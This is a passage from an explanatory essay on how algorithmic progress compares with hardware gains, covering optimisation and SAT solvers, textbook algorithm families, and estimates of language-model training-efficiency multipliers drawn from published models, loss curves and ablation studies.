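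Sometimes more computing power isn't enough. Bixby's 2017 slides describe a customer's problem with only 51 variables on which a solver examined 32 million branches in 1.4 days without getting any closer to an answer. The same difficulty arises in the tiny problem of finding whole numbers x and y, positive or negative, that make x + y as large as possible while 2x + 2y is at most 1. If fractions are allowed, the best total is ½. Whenever branch and bound restricts x, some branch can still reach ½ by moving y the other way, so the search alone would never end on any computer. But x + y has to be a whole number no greater than ½, so the answer is 0. A solver that makes this deduction before it starts searching finishes at once.

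Gains like that are hard to average. Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 practical problems, using identical computers. Multiplying the average gains between successive versions gives a speed-up of over 29,000 times. But according to Koch and colleagues, Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly and found an average speed-up of 68 times.

The direct figure is probably much too low. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the limit of about eight hours, and the 2007 version solved 67%. There is no way to tell how much longer the unfinished runs needed. The figure of 29,000 is the product of the gains from successive steps, each averaged over the problems that at least one of two neighbouring versions could solve. That set changes from step to step, so the product need not describe the gain on any fixed set of problems.

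The largest step, more than tenfold, came in 1998. Bixby says mathematicians had been publishing useful ideas for some thirty years, but commercial solvers used almost none of them until CPLEX's developers tried to add as many as they could. He blames the delay on the success of the existing programs, which had changed little since the 1970s. In this case, performance jumped long after people had the insights behind it.

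Bixby also makes a comparison like the chess engine swaps. He estimates that a 2017 solver on a 1991 computer would be about 300 times faster than a 1991 solver on a 2017 computer. The estimate is based on multiplying the gains of successive versions, so it has the same weakness as the figure of 29,000.

### Solvers from 2001 and 2020

Koch and colleagues compared the leading commercial solvers of about 2001 with those of 2020 on one modern PC. For each problem, they used the fastest solver of each generation. To measure the effect of hardware separately, they ran an old solver on both a Pentium III and the modern PC.

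| | Linear programs | Integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from hardware | about 20 times | about 20 times |
| Gain from algorithms | about 9 times | about 50 times |
| Total | about 180 times | about 1,000 times |
| Algorithms' share (logarithmic) | 42% | 57% |

These averages include only the problems that both generations could solve within a day. Of the 240 problems in the newest collection of integer programs, there were 149 that no old solver could finish in 24 hours, even on the modern PC. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149.

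The speed-up can take almost any value, depending on how one counts problems that a solver fails to solve within the time limit. With a limit of one hour, and each failure counted as one hour, the new solvers are 37 times faster. With a limit of 24 hours, and each failure counted as a hundred times the limit, they are 8,125 times faster. Koch and colleagues therefore report the speed-up on problems that both old and new solvers could solve separately from the number of newly solvable problems. This seems right, since there may be no amount of extra compute that would let the old solvers solve the newly solvable problems. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between two and 24 hours, so they solved few more problems when given twelve times as much computing time.

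The gain from each source also changes over a problem's lifetime. According to Koch and colleagues, an integer program nearly always first becomes solvable through better algorithms. Algorithms and hardware then both speed it up until people consider it easy, after which most of any further gain comes from hardware. A test will therefore favour hardware if its problems are easy, and algorithms if they were recently impossible to solve.

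Newer chess programs gain more from faster machines than older ones do, but in integer programming, better algorithms now reduce some of the benefit of newer hardware. Recent computers mostly offer more processor cores, which help by searching many branches at once, and better algorithms leave fewer branches to search. The old solvers finished two of the 339 test problems without any branching and the new ones finished 25, and extra cores help little on such problems.

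Old programs also can't make full use of new machines. Those from 2001 can't address more than four gigabytes of memory or use processor instructions introduced later, and most run on a single core. Koch and colleagues let the new solvers use up to eight cores when that was faster. Part of the factor of 50 therefore comes from the new programs' ability to use newer hardware, which is much like the adaptation that Christiano wanted to measure. Developers had also tuned the new solvers on these public test problems, which makes the algorithms look better than they would on unfamiliar ones.

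Solvers have continued to improve since 2020, when no leading solver used graphics processors. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that graphics processors now help with linear programs. It puts the combined speed-up from hardware and algorithms for integer programs since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold.

### Swapping solvers across twenty years

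For satisfiability, researchers have tested both old and new solvers on both old and new hardware. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 Pentium III and a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
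|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| At least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| At least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old computer solved an average of 94 problems, compared with 80 for old solvers on the new computer. The two groups tied at 124 when counting problems that at least one solver in the group could solve. Ho and colleagues cite the experiment as a sign that algorithms have mattered as much as hardware. The tie does mean that, at this level of performance, the new solvers' efficiency multiplier was about equal to the computer's speed-up.

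The other two cells show how much of the gain needed both the new solvers and the new computer. The average rises by 138 problems from old solvers on the old computer to new solvers on the new one. The new computer adds 27 problems for the old solvers and 97 for the new ones, so hardware's share of the gain is 20% if the computer changes first and 70% if the solvers do. Its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 45%. For problems that at least one solver could solve, hardware's share is a third or two thirds, depending on the order, and its Shapley value is exactly half. The joint gain might have been larger with harder problems, since the new solvers on the new computer had almost none left to solve.

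Clause learning is an important advance behind the newer methods. An older type of solver, DPLL, gives a variable a value, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. A solver with clause learning also works out which combination of choices caused the contradiction and adds a rule that stops it from trying that combination again.

Fichte and colleagues tested both methods in versions that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style, which reduces differences in programming skill. The DPLL version solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one, while the version with clause learning went from 31 to 98. DPLL benefited from the new computer only with the help of a further idea, which was to have another program simplify the formulas beforehand. It then went from four problems to 45.

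The gain from newer hardware varied widely between solvers. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the one twenty years newer, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won a major competition in 2019, solved the most problems on the new computer (195) but the fewest of any new solver on the old one (77). Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. A version written for a Pentium III might have done considerably better, so 77 could understate how much its ideas would have helped in 1999.

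Some choices in the experiment probably helped the new solvers. The test problems came from a collection often used to tune solvers, and the old computer had 1.5 gigabytes of memory, although each solver could use only 512 megabytes. But leaving out solvers that use many cores held back the new computer. Fichte and colleagues also picked problems that were neither hopeless for the old solvers nor trivial for the new ones, as an informative comparison required. An easier or harder set could have broken the tie, and they warn that the result may not hold for other problems.

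### Why better growth rates matter more on large problems

Textbook algorithms can be measured differently, because one can often count their steps without running them. For example, to sort a list of n items, bubble sort repeatedly goes through the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, which takes roughly n² steps. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results, which takes roughly n log₂ n steps.

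| Items | n² | n log₂ n | Efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | about 20 million | about 50,000 |

A computer 100 times as fast would make up for the worse algorithm on the short list, but on the long one it would still be about 500 times slower than the original computer running the better algorithm. The better algorithm's speedup is n/log₂ n, which grows with the size of the problem. A better growth rate therefore becomes more useful as faster computers lead people to take on larger problems.

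To see how common such improvements are, Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to identify 113 families of algorithms, each containing algorithms that solve the same problem. They calculated each family's yearly rate of improvement and compared the rates for 110 families with the growth in processor performance from 1978 to 2017.

| Problem size | Improvement per year, median family | Families that beat hardware |
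|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Families varied widely around the median. Nearly half improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a later algorithm avoided the exponential running time of the original, in which each added item multiplied the work. In those families, no plausible hardware progress could have replaced the better algorithm. In the typical family, algorithms improved faster than hardware only once problems reached about a trillion items.

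A family of algorithms can show no improvement because its best method is already as fast as possible. The algorithms in one family find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. For a list of n numbers, Ulf Grenander's brute-force method of 1977 took about n³ steps, and by 1982 Joseph Kadane had found one that takes about n. For a million numbers, that is about a trillion times fewer steps. The growth rate can't improve further, because any method has to read every number at least once. If the textbooks had recorded only Kadane's method, the family would have counted as one that never improved.

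Counting steps also misses some progress. Sherry and Thompson count an algorithm as better only if it improves the worst-case growth rate, and they don't count a change from one exponential method to another as an improvement. All the satisfiability solvers in the time-leap experiment can still take exponential time in the worst case, so their gains would not count. Linear programming solvers became nine times faster between 2001 and 2020 through better engineering and ways of simplifying problems in advance, although the theory advanced little.

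The method can also exaggerate progress. The matrix multiplication algorithms with the best known growth rates have such large constant factors that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented them. They checked for this problem by counting steps in detail for 65% of the algorithm families and found that the constant factors had generally not grown.

### From solvers to AI

Solvers are in one way cleaner evidence than recent chess engines, because people designed most of their methods directly instead of using compute to train them. Solvers also have to give the correct answer, so speed is the main thing to compare. Their record is good evidence that human insight can keep pace with decades of hardware progress, and that some problems remain impractical to solve until somebody finds a better method.

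The solver record is weaker evidence about how fast insight usually advances, because people keep careful records where progress has commercial value or where they compete, and they retell the most impressive cases. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* calls linear programming the related field with the most measured efficiency progress its authors knew of. Grace adds that easily measured qualities may improve faster than others because people aim at them. Sherry and Thompson drew their sample from textbooks, not from famous speed-ups, and found that the typical algorithm family improved more slowly than hardware at every problem size up to a billion. Textbooks favour problems that somebody found worth teaching, but this bias is probably smaller.

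Sherry and Thompson suggest that better algorithms have been especially important in machine learning because its datasets are so large. Their figures can't establish this, because they exclude methods that give approximate answers, as neural networks do. The sorting example depends on an old method whose number of steps grows faster than the amount of data. For a neural network of a given size, the compute needed for one pass through the training data already grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so a larger dataset doesn't by itself allow the same kind of saving.

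Grace's machine-learning records are closer to modern AI, but they measure accuracy and don't separate algorithms from hardware. Progress in these records also appeared to be levelling off. In 2012 the speech researcher Roger Moore thought that error rates in automatic transcription of conversations were approaching a floor of 20% to 50%. Neural networks trained with more data and compute have since achieved much lower error rates.

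## Estimates from the record of published AI models

Accuracy records like Grace's can't separate better algorithms from more compute. To separate them, researchers have recorded the training compute, performance and release date of published neural networks. This usually requires no new training, so one study can cover hundreds of models, including some that would cost many millions of dollars to reproduce. But developers didn't build these models as a controlled comparison, so researchers have to infer how well older methods would have done with today's compute.

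### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

One method follows the cost of a fixed level of performance:

1. Choose a score on some test.
2. List the models that reached that score with less training compute than any model before them.
3. Plot their compute against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and draw a line through the points. The slope gives the yearly efficiency multiplier.

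Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI used this method in their 2020 paper *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their fixed score was the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won a 2012 image-labelling contest and made neural networks popular. They trained each later design only until it matched that accuracy. By 2019, the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute needed had therefore halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain each year. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years would become about 11 times faster over the same seven years.

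More recent estimates for language models are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI.) It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with a capability index from the company Artificial Analysis, and fits a separate trend line for each level of the index. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a given level falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the slopes, with weights chosen by judgement, gives about 60-fold, or a halving every two months.

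The median is probably safer, because lines through a handful of models are sometimes absurdly steep, and a few of these can pull up an average. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. But the gap between two companies' models has little to do with discoveries made in the month between their releases.

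MIRI calls the quantity it measures "catch-up" progress because it concerns levels of capability that somebody has already reached. A developer who is catching up can copy published methods and train on the output of a leading model. The same year of research may help a frontier developer much less, because it can do neither. MIRI forecast 20-fold catch-up progress over the following year, with an 80% chance that the figure would be between 2 and 200.

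### A scaling law that includes the date

The other method uses models at every level of performance and fits one equation to all of them. In its simplest form, it adds time to the straight line between performance (P) and the logarithm of compute (C):

P = b₀ + g · t + k · log₁₀ C

As before, k is the number of points gained from ten times the compute. The variable t is the number of years since the start of the data, and b₀ is the height of the line at the start. Better methods raise the line by g points a year, so a year later a developer can get the same performance with g points' worth less compute. The yearly efficiency multiplier is therefore 10^(g/k). If better methods add 50 points a year and ten times the compute adds 100, the multiplier is 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

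Ho and colleagues fitted a more elaborate equation in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, with separate terms for the size of the network and the amount of training text. They measured performance by how well a model predicts text. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The calculation takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to "chocolate" after the first three words. The average of these values over all the words or word fragments in a text is the loss, also called log-perplexity. A lower loss means better prediction.

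Ho and colleagues used data on 231 models to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of nearly 3 each year. Gundlach and colleagues, who later tried to account for the efficiency gain by retraining old and new models, put the total at about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. That is a halving time of about nine months, within the range Ho and colleagues gave.

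Even so, Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in loss to compute and larger amounts of training data, and 5% to 40% to algorithms. The algorithms' share shrank after about 2018, when developers began to increase compute much faster. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was equivalent to almost two years of average algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, that is a little under an eightfold saving. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 rule for balancing the size of a network against its training data, was equivalent to 8 to 16 months. However, the equation can't reliably measure single innovations, according to the summary.

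These results depend on the form of the equation. Ho and colleagues tried dozens of versions and got a wide range of rates. The economist Parker Whitfill later found a bug in their code. Fixing it made little difference, but updated data widened the 95% range to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Loss on a standard text is a narrow measure of what a language model can do, and most other tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, addresses this by combining 38 tests. It assigns each model a capability and each test a difficulty on a common scale. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. The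 fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The next step is to find k, the gain from more compute alone. Models within one family differ in size but share the same methods and data, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates k from three families of four models each, all from Meta's LLaMA series. On average, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. The best models improved by 0.30 units a year beyond what compute explains, so the yearly multiplier is 10^(0.30/0.39), or about 6. The calculation leaves out models that learned from larger ones.

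The answer depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family used to estimate k | Units gained with ten times the compute | Yearly efficiency multiplier (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.46 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.28 | 20 (7 to 50) |

If compute adds less, better methods must explain more of the improvement, and each point they add would take more compute to match. The multiplier therefore rises steeply as k falls. The paper questions the LLaMA 3.1 result but gives no strong reason to exclude it.

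The estimated share of progress due to algorithms varies less with k than the multiplier does. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, then with the average k, compute adds about 0.27 units a year and better methods add 0.30. The sum is close to the 0.55 units a year by which the best models actually improved, and algorithms account for about half of it. Their share is about 45% with k from LLaMA 2 and about two thirds with k from LLaMA 3.1, although the multiplier is five times as large with LLaMA 3.1 as with LLaMA 2. Estimates of how much algorithms contributed to past progress are therefore more reliable than forecasts of how much compute a given capability will need next year.

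### From 1.1 to 300 times a year

Ho's 2026 review collected estimates for language models, of which these are the main ones:

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency multiplier | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, k from model families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| The same data, ordinary regression | 20 | 7 to 40 |
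| MIRI, median line | 16 | 2 to 200 (forecast) |

The estimates for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, range from about 1.1 to 300. Ho's best guess for all training is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. Over three years, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall 8-fold at the low end of that range and 125,000-fold at the high end.

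Ho still thinks a rate of several times a year is likely, because different methods give that rate and some simple comparisons support it. For example, OpenAI's small 2025 model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as its 2020 model GPT-3, but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho uses OpenAI's models without reasoning training to calculate a multiplier of 2 to 5 a year on this exam.

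A tenfold gain in efficiency every year is harder to believe over a long period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a gain of nearly a millionfold between them. Yet Ho finds their designs fairly similar, and attributes the gain partly to better data and partly to improvements whose effect depends on the scale of training. Nearly all the estimates assume that the rate is the same at every scale of training and in every laboratory.

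### Better laboratories with bigger budgets

In Ho's 2024 equation, all models released on the same date have methods of equal quality. Whitfill objected that methods differ between laboratories, which could make the estimated rate much too high or much too low. Ho calls this objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

The regression tends to overestimate k. Because the equation includes a time trend, k depends mostly on comparisons between models from around the same date, and those with more compute often come from better laboratories. Suppose ten times the compute actually adds 100 points, but laboratories with ten times the compute also have methods worth another 50. The regression then attributes 150 points to compute. If compute grows tenfold in two years and the best score rises by 300 points, better methods contributed 200 of them, equivalent to a hundredfold increase in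 compute. The regression attributes only 150 points to methods, and because it also values a tenfold increase in compute at 150 points, it estimates a multiplier of 10 instead of 100.

The error can also go the other way. If small laboratories get noticed only when their methods are unusually good, the models with less compute will have the better methods. In the same example, ten times the compute might then seem to add only 50 points, and the regression's estimate for better methods would be 250 points, a multiplier of 100,000. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, could be as much as nine times slower than Ho and colleagues estimated. That would turn a multiplier of 3 a year into about 1.13.

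Differences between laboratories can be large. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro using about one-fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of around half a million dollars. This gap between two developers in the same year is larger than most estimates of a full year's progress. Estimating k within a family of models avoids this problem because one laboratory made all the models. But only three families, all from Meta, had enough data, and leading laboratories may gain more or less from compute than Meta did.

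### Compute that the records miss

As the DistilBERT example showed, an efficiency multiplier is too high if it leaves out the compute behind a larger model used to train the new one. Ho points out that this method, called distillation, also doesn't fit the usual idea of effective compute. A developer whose largest training run used 10²⁵ operations can distil that model into one that needs much less compute, but can't use distillation to get a better model from another 10²⁵ operations. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without advancing the frontier. It can therefore inflate estimates of catch-up progress while being of little help in forecasting the next leading model. It is unlikely to explain all the measured progress, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find rapid gains.

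Post-training, which includes all training after a model has learned to predict text, causes a similar problem at the frontier. Developers publish little about how much compute it takes, but its benefits show up in a model's test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the capability of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 1.77 and that of its reasoning model o3, released less than a year later, at 2.51. At the average value of k, producing that gap would take about 80 times the training compute. If a database records only pretraining compute, and the two models used similar amounts, o3 looks about 80 times as efficient. That apparent gain comes partly from insight and partly from the extra compute that reasoning models use in training and at run time.

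Reasoning models also affect the measured trend. The same paper finds that the yearly gain of the best models rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units around April 2024. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Estimates that include this period may combine a large, possibly one-off advance with steady, smaller ones.

Developers may also train models to do well on the particular tests researchers use. If the gains don't carry over to other tasks, they make algorithmic progress look faster than it is. Ho thinks this should lower the estimates only slightly, because the models do get better at things nobody tested.

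### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that avoid some of these problems. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code that was kept out of training. Outside tests therefore have no influence on the results. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the correct next word fragment a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

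METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. This is surprising because, under scaling laws with unchanged methods, each tenfold increase in compute normally reduces loss by less than the one before. The acceleration suggests that compute grew faster, methods improved faster, or both.

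The factor of seven depends partly on how slow progress was before. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2's loss was barely better than that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older. After such a flat period, even a return to an ordinary pace would look like a sharp acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

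Some of the flatness might also come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into fragments, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new fragments are longer, each is harder to predict, so a better model can have the same loss per fragment as a worse one. Mowshowitz doubts that such effects explain the overall shape, though OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of test text is small.

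The chart shows loss against time rather than compute, and OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each model. Raschka wished for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, because without it one can't tell whether the company found better methods in 2026 or just trained much larger models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that it did both. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem, and then released a model that combined two years of research, followed by several larger ones. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the first of these models, from around March 2026, in similar terms. If gw is right, much of the apparent acceleration is delayed progress, and there is no reason to expect the new slope to last.

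Pretraining loss also leaves out everything that post-training adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The 80-fold gain in apparent efficiency between them therefore came almost entirely after pretraining. Combined capability indices also show no jump in early 2026 to match the one in loss. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long chains of reasoning, and that using them better can improve test results even when loss barely changes. Loss and capability indices may thus put the fastest progress in different years, and neither shows how much of that progress required more compute.

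### Anthropic's account of its Claude models

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, responded in early December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes the company's own loss curve. Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because the loss was still falling before then. The two companies used different test texts, so their loss levels aren't comparable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

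On the same day, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that better algorithms account for a large part of the recent gains in AI capability. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times describes the post in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). McCandlish said that outsiders overestimate the compute behind Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the industry, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far fewer.

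This is useful evidence because outside researchers usually have to guess the training compute of leading models. If they have overestimated it for recent Claude models, they have underestimated recent algorithmic progress. The figure also matters for regulation because California's AI safety law SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Anthropic had already proposed in June that the threshold for large developers be ten times lower.

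However, an upper limit on the compute used for one year's models doesn't show how fast compute grew. If the Claude models of 2025 used a tenth as much as those of 2026, compute could still explain a good part of the improvement. Anthropic has not published which methods it changed or how much compute each one saved. McCandlish's "algorithms" may also include better training data, as most outside estimates do. And the compute used for a single training run doesn't include the experiments that led to its methods.

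## Training old and new language-model methods side by side

Gundlach and colleagues trained language models with old and new methods on the same text, much as Hippke ran old and new chess engines on the same computer, rather than relying on statistics about published models. They wanted to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. In small networks, they could account for a gain of less than a hundredfold.

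### Removing one improvement at a time

The researchers started with a modern transformer that had 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers). In experiments called ablations, they replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler one. They then measured how much more compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that every version achieved.

| Newer component | Efficiency multiplier |
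|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters, instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, as a function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler formula for rescaling signals | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | under 1.05 |

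None of these changes cut compute by as much as a factor of two, and together they saved less than the separate results suggest. Gundlach and colleagues put four older components back at once, which gave them something close to the original 2017 transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but they measured only 1.33. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, a leading design before transformers. The predicted gain was a factor of 21.7, and they measured 7.9.

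They attribute this to developers choosing components that work well together. A Model T engine might run far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so someone who swapped only the engine would overestimate how much engines had improved. The invented ratings for two chess programs on two machines show the same effect, since the separate losses add up to more than the total gain.

The size of this overlap depends on the calculation. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs, whereas comparing individual runs gives 2.7 and 5.9. The overlap is therefore clear for the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, but it may be small for the four later changes alone, since 2.7 is not far from 3.55.

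Some improvements are hard to test in a tiny network, so the team took rough values from other papers. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, which is about 290 times too small to explain the estimate of 22,000.

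### Why the multiplier grows with compute

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. A transformer can access every earlier token directly, through an operation called attention. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTM and 29 million for the transformer. The final experiments ran for three days on eight graphics processors.

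No model can predict text perfectly, so loss never falls to zero. The team put the floor at 1.9 and studied the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor. For each design, a tenfold increase in compute cut the reducible loss by a nearly constant percentage. With C for training compute, the two curves are:

old method: reducible loss = a · C^(−α)

new method: reducible loss = b · C^(−β)

Suppose the old method uses compute C and the new one reaches the same loss with a smaller amount, C′. Then b · C′^(−β) = a · C^(−α), and solving for C′ gives (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β). The efficiency multiplier is C divided by C′:

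multiplier = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the multiplier grows with compute without limit, just as the gap between two straight lines of different slope keeps growing.

The fitted values were a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and β = 0.093 for the modern transformer. The multiplier therefore scales with C to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. With 10¹⁷ FLOP, the LSTM's reducible loss is about 2.9. The transformer reaches that loss with 7.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the multiplier is about 13.5. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget the paper uses for 2023, the multiplier is about 365. Even with both methods unchanged, the multiplier nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

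In that calculation, the LSTM has 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and the transformer has to match its loss. If the transformer has 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and the LSTM has to match its loss, the same two curves give a multiplier of about 3,600. The transformer reaches a much lower loss with that much compute, and the gap between the designs is wider at that loss. A multiplier "at 2023 compute" can therefore differ tenfold depending on which method has the 2023 compute. The comparison of Rebel with Stockfish 13 was similarly lopsided.

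The four later changes mostly shifted the curve and hardly affected its slope. The exponent was 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Replacing AdamW with SGD also made little difference to the slope, though training became less stable.

### Dividing compute between the model and its data

The other scale-dependent change was the Chinchilla rule of 2022, which corrected an earlier rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text. A transformer's training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can increase one only by reducing the other. The earlier rule, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, put most of any extra compute into larger networks. The Chinchilla rule increases parameters and training tokens at similar rates.

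With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the formulas in the paper by Gundlach and colleagues give these results:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 50 billion | 43 billion | 2.22 |
| Chinchilla rule | 6 billion | 370 billion | 2.12 |

A developer who followed the Chinchilla rule could have reached a loss of 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute, even though the difference in loss looks small. By the same formulas, the saving is about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 18 times at 10²⁴. The team calculated these figures without doing any training runs, by assuming that Chinchilla's published equation for loss is exactly right.

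The AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake lasted until 2022 because it mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it meant paying for many large runs with different settings.

### Where the 3,360-fold gain comes from

Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the gains multiply to about 3,360:

| Change | Efficiency multiplier | Share of the logarithm |
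|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer trained by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes thus account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues appear to give the 2023 budget to the newer method. On that assumption, their fitted curves put a 2017-style transformer about 1,400 times ahead of the LSTM, close to the 1,309 they report for the first two rows together.

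A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year. It is smaller than 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5, and the team thinks the gap could come from better data, many small innovations they didn't test, or errors in the exponents. The gain is far lower for small models. At 10¹⁶ FLOP it might be only about 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold improvement from hardware that doubles in speed every two years for a decade.

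On this account, most of the progress came from one new design and one corrected rule, not from a steady stream of discoveries. Both became more valuable each year as budgets grew.

### Progress relative to which method?

Gundlach and colleagues use an example to show that measured progress depends on the reference algorithm. In it, developers train the same modern mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with more compute each time but no new ideas. The model's efficiency multiplier grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at 2 relative to a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token.

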